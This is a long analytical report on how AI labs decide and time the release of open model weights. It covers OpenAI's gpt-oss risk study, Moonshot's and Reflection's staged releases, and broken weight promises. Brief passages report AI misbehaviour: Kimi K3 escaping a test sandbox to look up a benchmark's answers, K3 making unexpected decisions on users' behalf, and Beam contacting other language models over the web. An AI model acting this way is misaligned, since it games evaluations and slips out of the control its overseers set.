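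- added training data on finding errors in lab procedures;
- fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' scores, and reran the tests;
- built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that models could not have seen online;
- spelled out the assumed attacker's skills and resources;
- reported separately when a model failed because it refused and when it lacked the ability.

The attention to ProtocolQA made sense because an error in that test could have changed how OpenAI classified a model. METR noted that o3, which was close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA.

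OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons in the model card. The first was to give the model several attempts on every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this on some tests and expected little gain from doing it on all of them. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, but OpenAI said the test measured something the others missed. The third was to compare open and closed models while counting refusals as failures, to show where an open model could help with questions that closed ones refuse. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

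METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, but METR's tally adds up to eight. The difference is probably METR's request for clear criteria for the High rating, which OpenAI listed as done and METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI had told METR that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

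The review is weakest here because outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the point at which OpenAI would have held back the weights. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR said it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published study and the earlier draft.

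Even so, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave OpenAI credit for doing the fine-tuning, seeking useful outside advice and publishing which recommendations it had rejected. He added that the company had once promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models but had quietly dropped the promise.

### Did the study cause the delay?

OpenAI planned the study before either postponement, and at least some of the work was under way by then. According to their reference list, the researchers consulted sources for the hacking contests on May 16, 2025. They also wrote that SecureBio had finished its analysis before Kimi K2 launched, which was on July 11, so some version of the altered gpt-oss already existed when Altman announced that OpenAI needed more tests.

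Other work must have come later. OpenAI could only have compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 after Kimi K2 launched, and the same reference list includes a source consulted on August 1, four days before gpt-oss was released. The outside review is harder to date. Fourteen business days from July 11 would have ended on July 31, within the delay, but the reviewers saw results only for o4-mini, which suggests they read the draft earlier.

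OpenAI most likely used the July delay to finish and check a study it had mostly done, and to update its comparisons. It has never said which areas it meant by "high-risk", or whether an unwelcome result caused the delay. It also worked with deployment companies and early business partners before launch, so safety testing may not have taken up all of the time.

The delay also changed how gpt-oss compared with other open models. SecureBio had found the altered gpt-oss ahead of the best open model it tested, but a few weeks later OpenAI found Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking competitive with the altered version. The marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss had fallen because other companies had published stronger models. A developer that measures only marginal risk can therefore get a more favourable result by waiting, even if it does nothing to make its own model safer.

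### What the study could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and left out important skills; for instance, it contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing a task among several AI agents. They also suggested that an attacker might gain something by restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. The o4-mini comparison makes large, easy gains from this less likely, but they didn't test it directly.

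The assumed attacker also had limited resources. METR pointed out that nobody had asked it to consider better-funded organisations that might increase the model's abilities, by accident or on purpose. For example, it said, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, and an attacker could then start from that version without paying for the training.

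The researchers also didn't account for how easy a model is to use. Kimi K2 has about nine times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single data-centre chip. Two models with equal test scores can differ a good deal in how useful they are to someone with little money. Wallace and colleagues listed this omission among the study's limits. Mowshowitz raised it too, though he wasn't sure how much it mattered to malicious users.

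Mowshowitz's larger objection to the comparison with existing models was that no single release adds much risk, yet the total risk keeps growing. GPT-2's small steps raised a similar problem, but here the steps are spread across companies. He accepted that OpenAI's restraint would achieve little if other companies kept publishing regardless. Wallace and colleagues shared the concern about accumulating risk and said developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of small steps doesn't make open models dangerous. For gpt-oss, that protection depended on the High threshold, which OpenAI kept private.

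Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release made the world safer on balance. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt still saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss-120b to have been High. That is a considerable chance of a wrong rating for a release that can't be reversed.

### How the result has aged

People published versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards after the release, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's reasoning, which assumed that they would.

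The conclusion about gpt-oss itself has become easier to defend, because its marginal risk shrinks as stronger open-weight models appear and attackers have less reason to choose it. Its absolute risk could still rise as attackers' tools and training methods improve, even though the weights stay the same.

The study's results are less reassuring for newer models. On July 17, 2025, less than a week after postponing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it treated as High in biology and chemistry. The low cybersecurity scores came largely from poor planning and tool use, which developers were working to improve for commercial reasons. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back in August 2026, had made gains in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that developers would then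 need new ways to make open releases safe.

The study's method has lasted better than its numbers, and Thinking Machines later used the same kind of test. In 2025, the researchers wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release the model. When the study appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, they changed the summary to say that the results had led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited (Wallace et al., 2026).

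OpenAI also paid for testing after the release. On August 5 it opened a red-teaming challenge with a $500,000 prize fund and promised to publish the validated findings, as Infosecurity Magazine also reported. Entrants could find problems that OpenAI had missed, and other developers could learn from the findings. But the weights were already public, so the findings could not affect the decision to release them.

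## How do labs now trial a model before publishing its weights?

OpenAI let only invited outsiders use gpt-oss before it published the weights. In 2026 some labs have first offered a new model to users on the lab's own servers, named a date for the weights, and published them on time. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The US start-up Reflection AI did a narrower version with Beam, its first model. The waits lasted eleven or twelve days. Reflection was still testing Beam for safety when the wait began. Moonshot explained only K3's wait, saying it was to get other companies ready to run the model.

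### Kimi K3: eleven days for the software to catch up

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 in its apps, coding tool and API, and promised to release the weights by July 27. In its launch post, Moonshot said it was "working closely with inference partners and open-source maintainers" to settle technical details and make the rollout reliable. Inference partners are companies that run a model on their own servers and sell access to it. The maintainers look after free programs, such as vLLM, that these companies use to run models.

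Hosting K3 efficiently was a real technical problem. Programs such as coding assistants send a model many requests in a row that repeat most of the same text, so hosting software usually saves its work on the repeated part, a technique called prefix caching. Moonshot acknowledged that K3's new form of attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words matter for the next one, made ordinary prefix caching difficult. It wrote a version that worked for vLLM and promised to release it with the model.

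Moonshot's prices give an idea of how much this mattered. It charged $3.00 per million tokens (word fragments) of new input and $0.30 for input already in the cache, and it reported that more than 90% of input in coding work came from the cache. At exactly 90%, the average price was:

0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3.00 = $0.57 per million tokens

A host without a working cache would have to process all of that input afresh, which would cost $3.00 at Moonshot's rates, about five times as much. Moonshot's prices aren't the host's own costs, but such a host would still have struggled to compete. Moonshot also recommended running K3 on linked systems of at least 64 specialised chips, so the first serious users of the weights were likely to be companies.

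Demand for the hosted model was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after a few days.

On July 27 Moonshot published K3's weights with a technical report and three pieces of its own infrastructure, MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The Decoder (2026) described them as a library that helps the chips communicate, fast routines for the new attention method, and tools for running AI agents at scale. Moonshot had put off further details of K3's design, training and evaluation until this report, so customers and outside testers, including the government agencies that examined K3, did not have the report during the trial.

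Moonshot has not announced any change to K3 during those eleven days. At launch it had listed two faults. K3's answers could become unstable if a program failed to send back all of the model's earlier reasoning, or if someone switched to K3 partway through a session with another model. K3 could also be too proactive and make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Moonshot advised using compatible software and giving the model stricter instructions, but didn't promise to fix either fault before publishing the weights.

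*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. The weights were already public by then, and it isn't clear whether this was the same excessive initiative that Moonshot had warned about.

### What the licences ask of companies

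Moonshot's licences became stricter between K2 and K3. For K2, in July 2025, the company added one paragraph to the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people do almost anything with a piece of software. The paragraph, which Willison quoted, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently. The K3 licence added the separate agreement for hosts with more than $20 million in revenue. Lv still called it a modified MIT licence, but the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* called it restrictive.

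Metro Libre reported two similar conditions for K3.1 Pro in *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that offers the model to others as a service must sign an agreement with Moonshot if it takes in more than $20 million a year. The rule about displaying the name applies at $20 million a month, twelve times as much, or at 100 million monthly users.

The resale rule mainly affects hosting companies, the kind of business Moonshot was helping to prepare for K3. Moonshot may have spent some of the wait negotiating these agreements as well as fixing software, though it hasn't said so.

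Beam's licence has no such thresholds. Reflection chose Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use by companies of any size.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a cut made before the trial

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on October 23 and published the weights twelve days later, on November 4. Some Chinese reports date both events a day later because they use Beijing time. Moonshot promised the weights "by Nov 4" in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, directly after listing where people could already use the model, but gave no reason for the date.

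K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. As Moonshot increased this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did about it. The company traced the skill to two sources:

- security-related material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first training on large amounts of text and the later fine-tuning;
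- security tasks among the exercises for reinforcement learning.

Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier concluded that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That conclusion fits the first source better than the second, since someone had put security tasks in the training mix.

Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test, xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel and the programming platform Node.js. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to run code of its choosing on the target, with the software's usual defences switched on. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

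Constantin reported the scores of K3 and of DeepSeek's rival open model on the same test, and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* added that of GLM-5.3:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

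The last column is an inference. All five percentages match a whole number of tasks out of 21, which would be an odd coincidence if the test had a different number (a multiple such as 42 is possible, but only if every model solved an even number). If there are 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the data removed, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Even taken at face value, the reduction in score was modest. K3.1 Pro trained without the data removal scored 57.2 points more than K3, and removing the data took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Someone who can make more than three attempts would probably recover some of the lost points. OpenAI similarly found that filtering biological material out of gpt-oss's training data made no measurable difference to its test scores. Filtering seems to do little when a skill also comes from general ability. Moonshot's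 comparison also doesn't cover an attacker who downloads the model and retrains it on the missing material, an attack that OpenAI did simulate.

Still, without the cut, K3.1 Pro would have been the best open-weight model on this test instead of ranking just below DeepSeek's model, though the gap in either case may be a single task.

Moonshot justified the release by a different comparison. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It added that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier objected that outsiders couldn't check this because the comparison used an internal test. But the table of results that ITHome reproduced has no scores for closed models on xdev-bench-hard. It compares them with K3.1 Pro on two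 other tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

These scores support Moonshot's claim that it stayed behind the frontier, but the frontier is a doubtful baseline. People who download K3.1 Pro can remove its safeguards, and Moonshot can't cut off their access, so an open model may add to what attackers can do even if it ranks below every closed one. Marginal risk is better measured against models people can already download, and K3.1 Pro scores well above GLM-5.3 on all three tests.

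Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations inspect old software that is seldom checked for security flaws. Maier took this argument seriously and credited the company with publishing a comparison with and without the cuts, which developers rarely do.

Moonshot removed the data during training and measured the effect before the hosted trial began, then reported both scores when it launched the model on October 23. Outsiders had twelve days to object to an 81% score before the weights became public, but Moonshot didn't invite objections or say what result would make it withhold the weights.

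Political pressure may have encouraged Moonshot to make the cuts or publicise them. The White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The week before the launch, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or search for vulnerabilities. China's proposal almost certainly came too late to influence the training, which would have taken longer than a week.

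### Beam: a waitlist while the testing finished

Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024 (CNA, *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*). The company announced Beam on October 5, 2026. The model has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Reflection presented openness as the point of the product, and its chief executive said that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

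According to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), Beam was still in final red-teaming and evaluation when Reflection announced it, and only a select group from a waitlist could use it. Reflection promised to publish the weights later in October.

Reflection had already done some safety work in training. It trained a second model for safety and alignment from the same starting point as Beam, then combined the two through distillation, which means training one model to imitate others. Reflection had also seen Beam do things it hadn't directly trained it to do. Beam's browsing scores improved during a phase of training with no browsing tasks, and when it had access to the web, it began to look for other language models and send them questions. Help Net Security advised users to log this behaviour before giving Beam network access.

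Reflection published the weights on October 16, eleven days after the announcement, along with the recipes for the later stages of training, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. It had promised to publish its safety results in a technical report released with the weights, and to open-source the safety tests it had built.

Safety results published with the weights can warn users and help other developers, but they come too late for anyone outside the company to use them to argue for a longer wait. Moonshot had also published K3's technical report with the weights. It published K3.1 Pro's cyber scores before the weights, so in that respect its second trial was better than Reflection's.

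Reflection left itself more room than Moonshot. It promised the weights for October without naming a day, so it could have held them for another two weeks without missing a deadline. Moonshot named a specific day each time, so a problem found just before release would have forced it to either publish anyway or miss the date. A loose date is less useful to the companies waiting for the weights, but it gives a developer more time to finish testing.

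Reflection had other reasons not to wait long. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reported that distribution partners would have Beam ready on release day, and that Reflection was already training a successor. Beam also trailed models that anyone could download. On one version of Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, it scored 80.1, against 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A long delay would therefore have withheld little new capability from the public, at least in coding, though Reflection is not on record as making that argument.

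### The three waits side by side

| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access | July 16 | October 23 | Waitlist announced October 5 |
| Who had it | Users of Moonshot's apps and API | Users of Moonshot's apps and API | A select group |
| Promised date for the weights | By July 27 | By November 4 | Later in October |
| Actual date | July 27 | November 4 | October 16 |
| Days held back | 11 | 12 | 11, from the announcement |
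| Reason given | Preparing hosting companies and open-source software | None attached to the date | Final red-teaming and evaluation still under way |
| Changes announced during the wait | None | None; Moonshot had removed the cyber data earlier | None |
| Published with the weights | Technical report, custom licence, three infrastructure tools | Custom licence | Post-training recipes |

Both developers kept their promised dates. For Beam, as for GLM-5.3, the count starts at the announcement.

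### What else the wait might have been for

Giving partners time to prepare is the best-supported explanation for the wait, and it is the official one for K3. There are signs of it for K3.1 Pro too. On the day the weights came out, Huawei announced that the model already ran on its Ascend chips. Huawei credited its earlier work on K3 and said that its team had begun analysing the new model in advance, according to ITHome's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署* (2026). K3.1 Pro replaces some of K3's attention layers with a sparse kind, which skips part of the computation, and Huawei had to write new code for it. To do that before November 4, Huawei presumably had unpublished technical details from Moonshot, and perhaps the weights, which would make the wait a small private release as well.

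Partner preparation explains why the weights came later than the hosted model, but not why Moonshot opened the hosted model first. Moonshot could have waited until its partners were ready and launched everything on one day, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The second wait was also a day longer than the first, even though hosts had already learned to run K3, which K3.1 Pro is built on. Moonshot may have got used to allowing about a week and a half.

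**Early revenue** may be one reason to run a trial. A company can start earning as soon as its own servers are ready, and no competitor can host the model until the weights are published. It is an inference that this motivated Moonshot, but the company had an obvious interest in it. The closed subscriptions make this explanation less certain, because if Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay, it gained less from keeping other hosts out. Publishing the weights would even have relieved some of the demand on its servers. The licence's resale rule protects Moonshot's long-term income more than an eleven-day head start does, because the rule still applies after the weights are public. Early revenue is a poor explanation for Beam, since so few people could use it before the release.

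A staged release gets press coverage twice, at launch and again when the weights are published. K3's countdown page on Hugging Face offered to email people when the weights arrived, and 230 people were waiting with less than two days to go. That is a small audience for a model of this size, so the page probably mattered less for publicity than the press coverage on both dates.

Moonshot's second trial also gave the company a result it could promote. On the day the K3.1 Pro weights came out, the model ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which draws on signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands in real users' sessions with AI agents. The ranking used more than 17,500 sessions, nearly all of which must have taken place on hosted versions, since almost nobody else had the files. ITHome put the ranking and the release of the weights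 in the same headline. There is no evidence that Moonshot planned the trial for this purpose, but a model whose weights are published on its first day has no such record to advertise.

Users of a hosted model will find problems that its developer missed, and the developer can correct them before releasing the weights. This would be the best safety argument for a hosted trial, but it has the least evidence. Moonshot hasn't reported using either trial this way, and eleven days is a short time to collect complaints, retrain a very large model and test it again. It may have made small corrections without announcing them. Reflection is more likely to have fixed faults during the wait, because its red-teaming was still going on, but it hasn't described any.

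A developer could have all of these reasons for delaying the weights at once. For safety, it matters whether any of them would lead the developer to wait longer after a bad result. Partners who aren't ready would lead it to wait, but revenue and publicity wouldn't. Safety testing would extend the delay only if the developer had decided beforehand that it could.

### Not every lab waits

These three cases are easy to find because their developers announced two dates, but other recent releases had only one. Moonshot ran two of the three trials, but it doesn't always run one. It released Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model, on June 12, 2026, about five weeks before K3, with the weights available on the first day, according to Digital Applied (2026).

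The difference may be that Moonshot waits when a model is hard for others to run, which would have little to do with how dangerous it is. K2.7 Code succeeded an earlier model in the K2 line, so hosting companies probably had most of the software they needed. K3 had a new design, and K3.1 Pro changed part of it. Three releases are too few to settle the matter, and K2.7 Code was also a smaller release with less publicity or revenue at stake, which could also explain the difference.

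Developers that wait before publishing weights do so for different reasons. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August for safety evaluation, after the model had made gains in hacking. Moonshot held back K3.1 Pro for two days less, though that model had made a much larger gain over its predecessor, at least on Moonshot's own test.

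## What happens when promised weights come late or never?

Moonshot, Reflection and Z.ai published their weights on time in 2026. Other developers have taken months longer than they said, changed the model before publishing it, or published nothing. Some had never promised to publish the weights, and people expected them only because the developer had published the weights of its earlier models.

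| Model | What the developer said | What followed | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024: within days | Weights that month | Public, any use allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024: within six months, for academic use | Code and weights that November | Academics must apply for the weights |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025: a preview, no date | Repeated delays | Never released, probably dropped |
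| Grok 2 | February 2025: probably within a few months | Weights in August 2025 | Public, restricted licence |
| Grok 3 | August 2025: in about six months | Further promises | No release on record |
| Qwen3.8-Max | July 2026: "soon" | Weights on August 8 | Public, custom licence |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026: planned, no date | An altered version on October 15 | Public, limited commercial terms |
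| Qwen4-Max | No known promise | Hosted launch in November 2026 | Hosted only |

Mozilla used the label "Weights promised, not shipped" in a ranking of the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, as of September 1, 2026. Muse Spark 1.2 fitted the description that day, because Meta had promised the weights in August and didn't publish them until October. Qwen3.8-Max had fitted it until August 8. Grok 3, the most overdue model in the table, was almost certainly too old by then to rank in the top ten, so a ranking of leading models misses the oldest broken promises.

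### Meta: one model dropped, another opened after 66 days

Meta had published the weights of its main Llama models since 2023, so people expected it to do the same with Llama 4 Behemoth, which it previewed on April 5, 2025. In an announcement that Willison quoted, Meta's head of generative AI wrote that Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and maths tests. Meta then moved the release from April to June, and later to autumn at the earliest, because the model wasn't improving enough, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted*.

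Meta kept Behemoth's weights private because the model was disappointing, and danger or lost income had little to do with it. Closed developers drop models too. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Meta still got some use out of Behemoth by training the smaller Llama 4 Maverick partly to imitate it, and it published Maverick's weights.

Lockwood's account that Meta abandoned Behemoth is the best evidence of the model's current status. 0dev's *Meta Open-Sources Muse Spark 1.2 Amid Llama 4 Behemoth Release Delays*, an automated summary from August 2026, describes Behemoth as still in training. But it also wrongly describes the Muse Spark 1.2 weights as already published, so it deserves little trust.

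Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, launched as a closed model in April 2026, available mainly in Meta's own products "at least for the moment" (Fortune, 2026). Two days before the launch, Axios reported that Meta planned to release closed versions first, for safety and competitive reasons, and open versions later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the Muse family would include "new open source models" (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

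Meta became more specific on August 10, when it said it would open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. It also launched Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models for laptops (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Meta had trained the Glimmer models to imitate the larger, closed Muse Spark. It published the small models at once but only promised to open the large one.

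Meta kept that promise on October 15, when it published the weights as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the 1.2 model. The weights came 66 days after the promise, a wait six times as long as Moonshot's for Kimi K3. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains part of the wait. Meta gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and found that it met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. Seven outside companies offered the model through their APIs on the first day, so Meta had probably also been preparing them.

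Meta is on record as having changed a model for its open release. The model people can download therefore differs from the one customers had been using, so their experience is an imperfect guide to it. Meta had a similar problem in April 2025, when it entered a specially tuned Llama 4 in a chatbot ranking and the public version performed worse. Muse Spark Open's licence also limits commercial use. Meta says "many developers" can use the model for free, which implies that others can't.

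### xAI: each Grok slower than the last

Elon Musk's company xAI promised to open each Grok model once its successor was ready. Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission, and on March 11 he announced that xAI would open its own model within days, Verdict reported. xAI published the first, Grok-1, six days later under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. xAI gave up little by making the promise, which supported Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become too closed.

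When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would release Grok 2's weights once the new model was stable, probably within a few months. xAI released them six months later. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, the licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects but bars people from using Grok 2 to train other large models.

By then Grok 2 was a year old and attracted little interest. xAI's Hugging Face page for the model showed about 9,000 downloads in a month and listed no company hosting it.

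Musk was still making such promises two months after the Grok 3 weights were due. On April 30, 2026, during his court case against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked him whether xAI had open-sourced its advanced versions of Grok. Musk replied, "No, but it will", according to The Verge's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*.

In November, Musk responded to questions about the Chinese models inside Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, which had also bought xAI. He said his companies offered no open-source models. Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* (2026) treats this as wordplay on the difference between open source and open weights. The remark was about Cursor, so it doesn't withdraw the promise to release Grok 3's weights, which are now more than nine months late.

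### Alibaba: a promise kept, then a closed successor

According to Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models and wrote about the Kimi K3 launch in July 2026, Alibaba had traditionally offered its largest Qwen models only as hosted services. The weekend after that launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said the weights would come "soon". Customers could try the preview at a tenth of the standard price. The Decoder wrote that Alibaba was probably trying to disrupt K3's momentum.

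Alibaba launched the finished model, Qwen3.8-Max, on August 3 and planned to publish the weights the following week, according to Quartz (2026). It published them slightly early, on August 8, about three weeks after the preview, and they are still available on Qwen's Hugging Face page. Alibaba attached a custom licence and launched the model without a technical report or model card, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It released a much smaller, 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model under Apache 2.0.

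In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights and said that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This broke no known promise, because the July announcement covered only Qwen 3.8. Lambert had taken that announcement as a sign that Chinese companies might be moving further towards openness. With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba was again selling its best model only as a hosted service, though it could still publish the weights.

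### AlphaFold 3: a promise made under protest

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, described it in Nature in May 2024. They published an outline of the algorithm but not the code or the weights. Other scientists could use the model on a free website that limited daily use and the choice of molecules.

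Hundreds of researchers protested to the journal that they couldn't properly check or build on the result. Within days Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so that November. Academics still have to apply for the weights, and the terms exclude commercial use, which protects Isomorphic's business.

Other groups had been building their own versions in the meantime. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released one, Boltz-1, in the same month under a licence that allows commercial use, and reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

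Google DeepMind and xAI promised weights on about the same timeline, but only xAI missed its deadline. The difference may be that scientists needed AlphaFold 3 for their work and could put pressure on the journal as well as the company, while few people had much use for an old Grok.

### Why a lab can earn more by keeping its weights

Developers spend much of a model's cost on training, before the first customer arrives. After that, each answer costs only the computing needed to produce it. To recover the training cost, a lab has to charge more than the computing cost:

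Income towards training = (price − computing cost) × amount sold

While the lab keeps the weights private, nobody else can sell the same model, so only competition from other models limits the price. Once the lab publishes them, any company with enough of the right chips can sell the identical model without having paid to train it, so it can undercut the lab and still make a profit. Other hosts can then undercut that company, until the price is only a little above the cost of running the model.

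Suppose a lab sells 50 million units of a million tokens each, at $3 a unit, and computing costs $1 a unit. That leaves $100 million towards training. After it publishes the weights, competition pushes the price down to $1.10. If total use triples and the lab keeps a third of the market, it still sells 50 million units but earns only $5 million. These figures are invented, but they show why more users don't make up for a lower margin unless the lab earns money from them in some other way.

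Real prices have fallen quickly. Mozilla found that the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, halving in price roughly every seven and a half months. Competition between hosts explains only part of the drop, because chips also improved and smaller models became more capable. Prices sometimes rise, too, as when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, more than doubled its price for output in August 2026.

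A lab can limit its losses by choosing which model to publish. Small models bring in developers who may later pay for the large one. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, Lambert describes Qwen's small models as a way of bringing developers to Alibaba's cloud. A lab gives up less income by publishing an older model, because customers can get similar quality from someone else's public weights once open models catch up. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months.

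By that estimate, Grok 3 lost most of its commercial value during 2025, so lost sales can't easily explain why xAI still hasn't published it. xAI hasn't given a reason, but it may have built newer models on Grok 3 that it wants to protect, or it may never have made the release a priority.

Licences offer a compromise. Moonshot's resale rule, for example, could let it collect some of the income that competition would otherwise take away.

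Labs with the best models have the strongest incentive to withhold weights. In Mozilla's September ranking, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. A lab in fifth place has less pricing power to lose, and publishing its weights can also reduce the leaders' earnings. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI development. Lambert agreed on the economics, saying that strong open models cut closed labs' margins, which leaves them less to reinvest and makes them less attractive to investors. He thinks this is good for society.

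### Why some labs publish anyway

Lambert, who has visited several Chinese labs, thinks they first opened their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco. Open weights have brought them many users. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of them. DeepSeek also overtook Google in requests that month, ending Google's 51-week lead. These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they exclude customers who buy directly from a closed lab.

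Publishing also lets hosting companies serve a model on their own chips, so a lab that can't serve all its customers loses less by releasing the weights. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for K3, and existing users reported constant errors. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, told Lambert that the service was overloaded and much slower than GPT. He said that hosts now often receive weights before publication and then compete on speed, partly for the prestige.

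Customers may also trust open weights more, because anyone who has downloaded a model can check the developer's claims about it and keep using it after the developer raises prices or retires the hosted version. But wide use doesn't always lead to lasting business. A 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that open models reached production (everyday use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributed the gap to the tools for running open models, not to the models' abilities.

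Meta's reasons are partly political. Zuckerberg's August essay argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and that the United States needed open models to compete with Chinese ones. Nolan saw the change as a way to stand out from closed rivals and win support from users and the government, after Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This makes sense for Meta, which sells advertising and has less to lose from cheaper AI than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

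A lab can gain some of these benefits by promising to release weights, before giving anything up. Lambert listed K3 as an open-weight model in July, with an asterisk, while Moonshot was still its only seller. During that period a lab attracts interest as an open developer while keeping all the sales income. Breaking the promise mainly damages its reputation, so it has little reason to set an early date unless it expects to meet it. A company choosing a model can avoid depending on such promises by not counting weights as open until they are available, as Mozilla did in its ranking.

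## What can outside testers learn before the weights are public?

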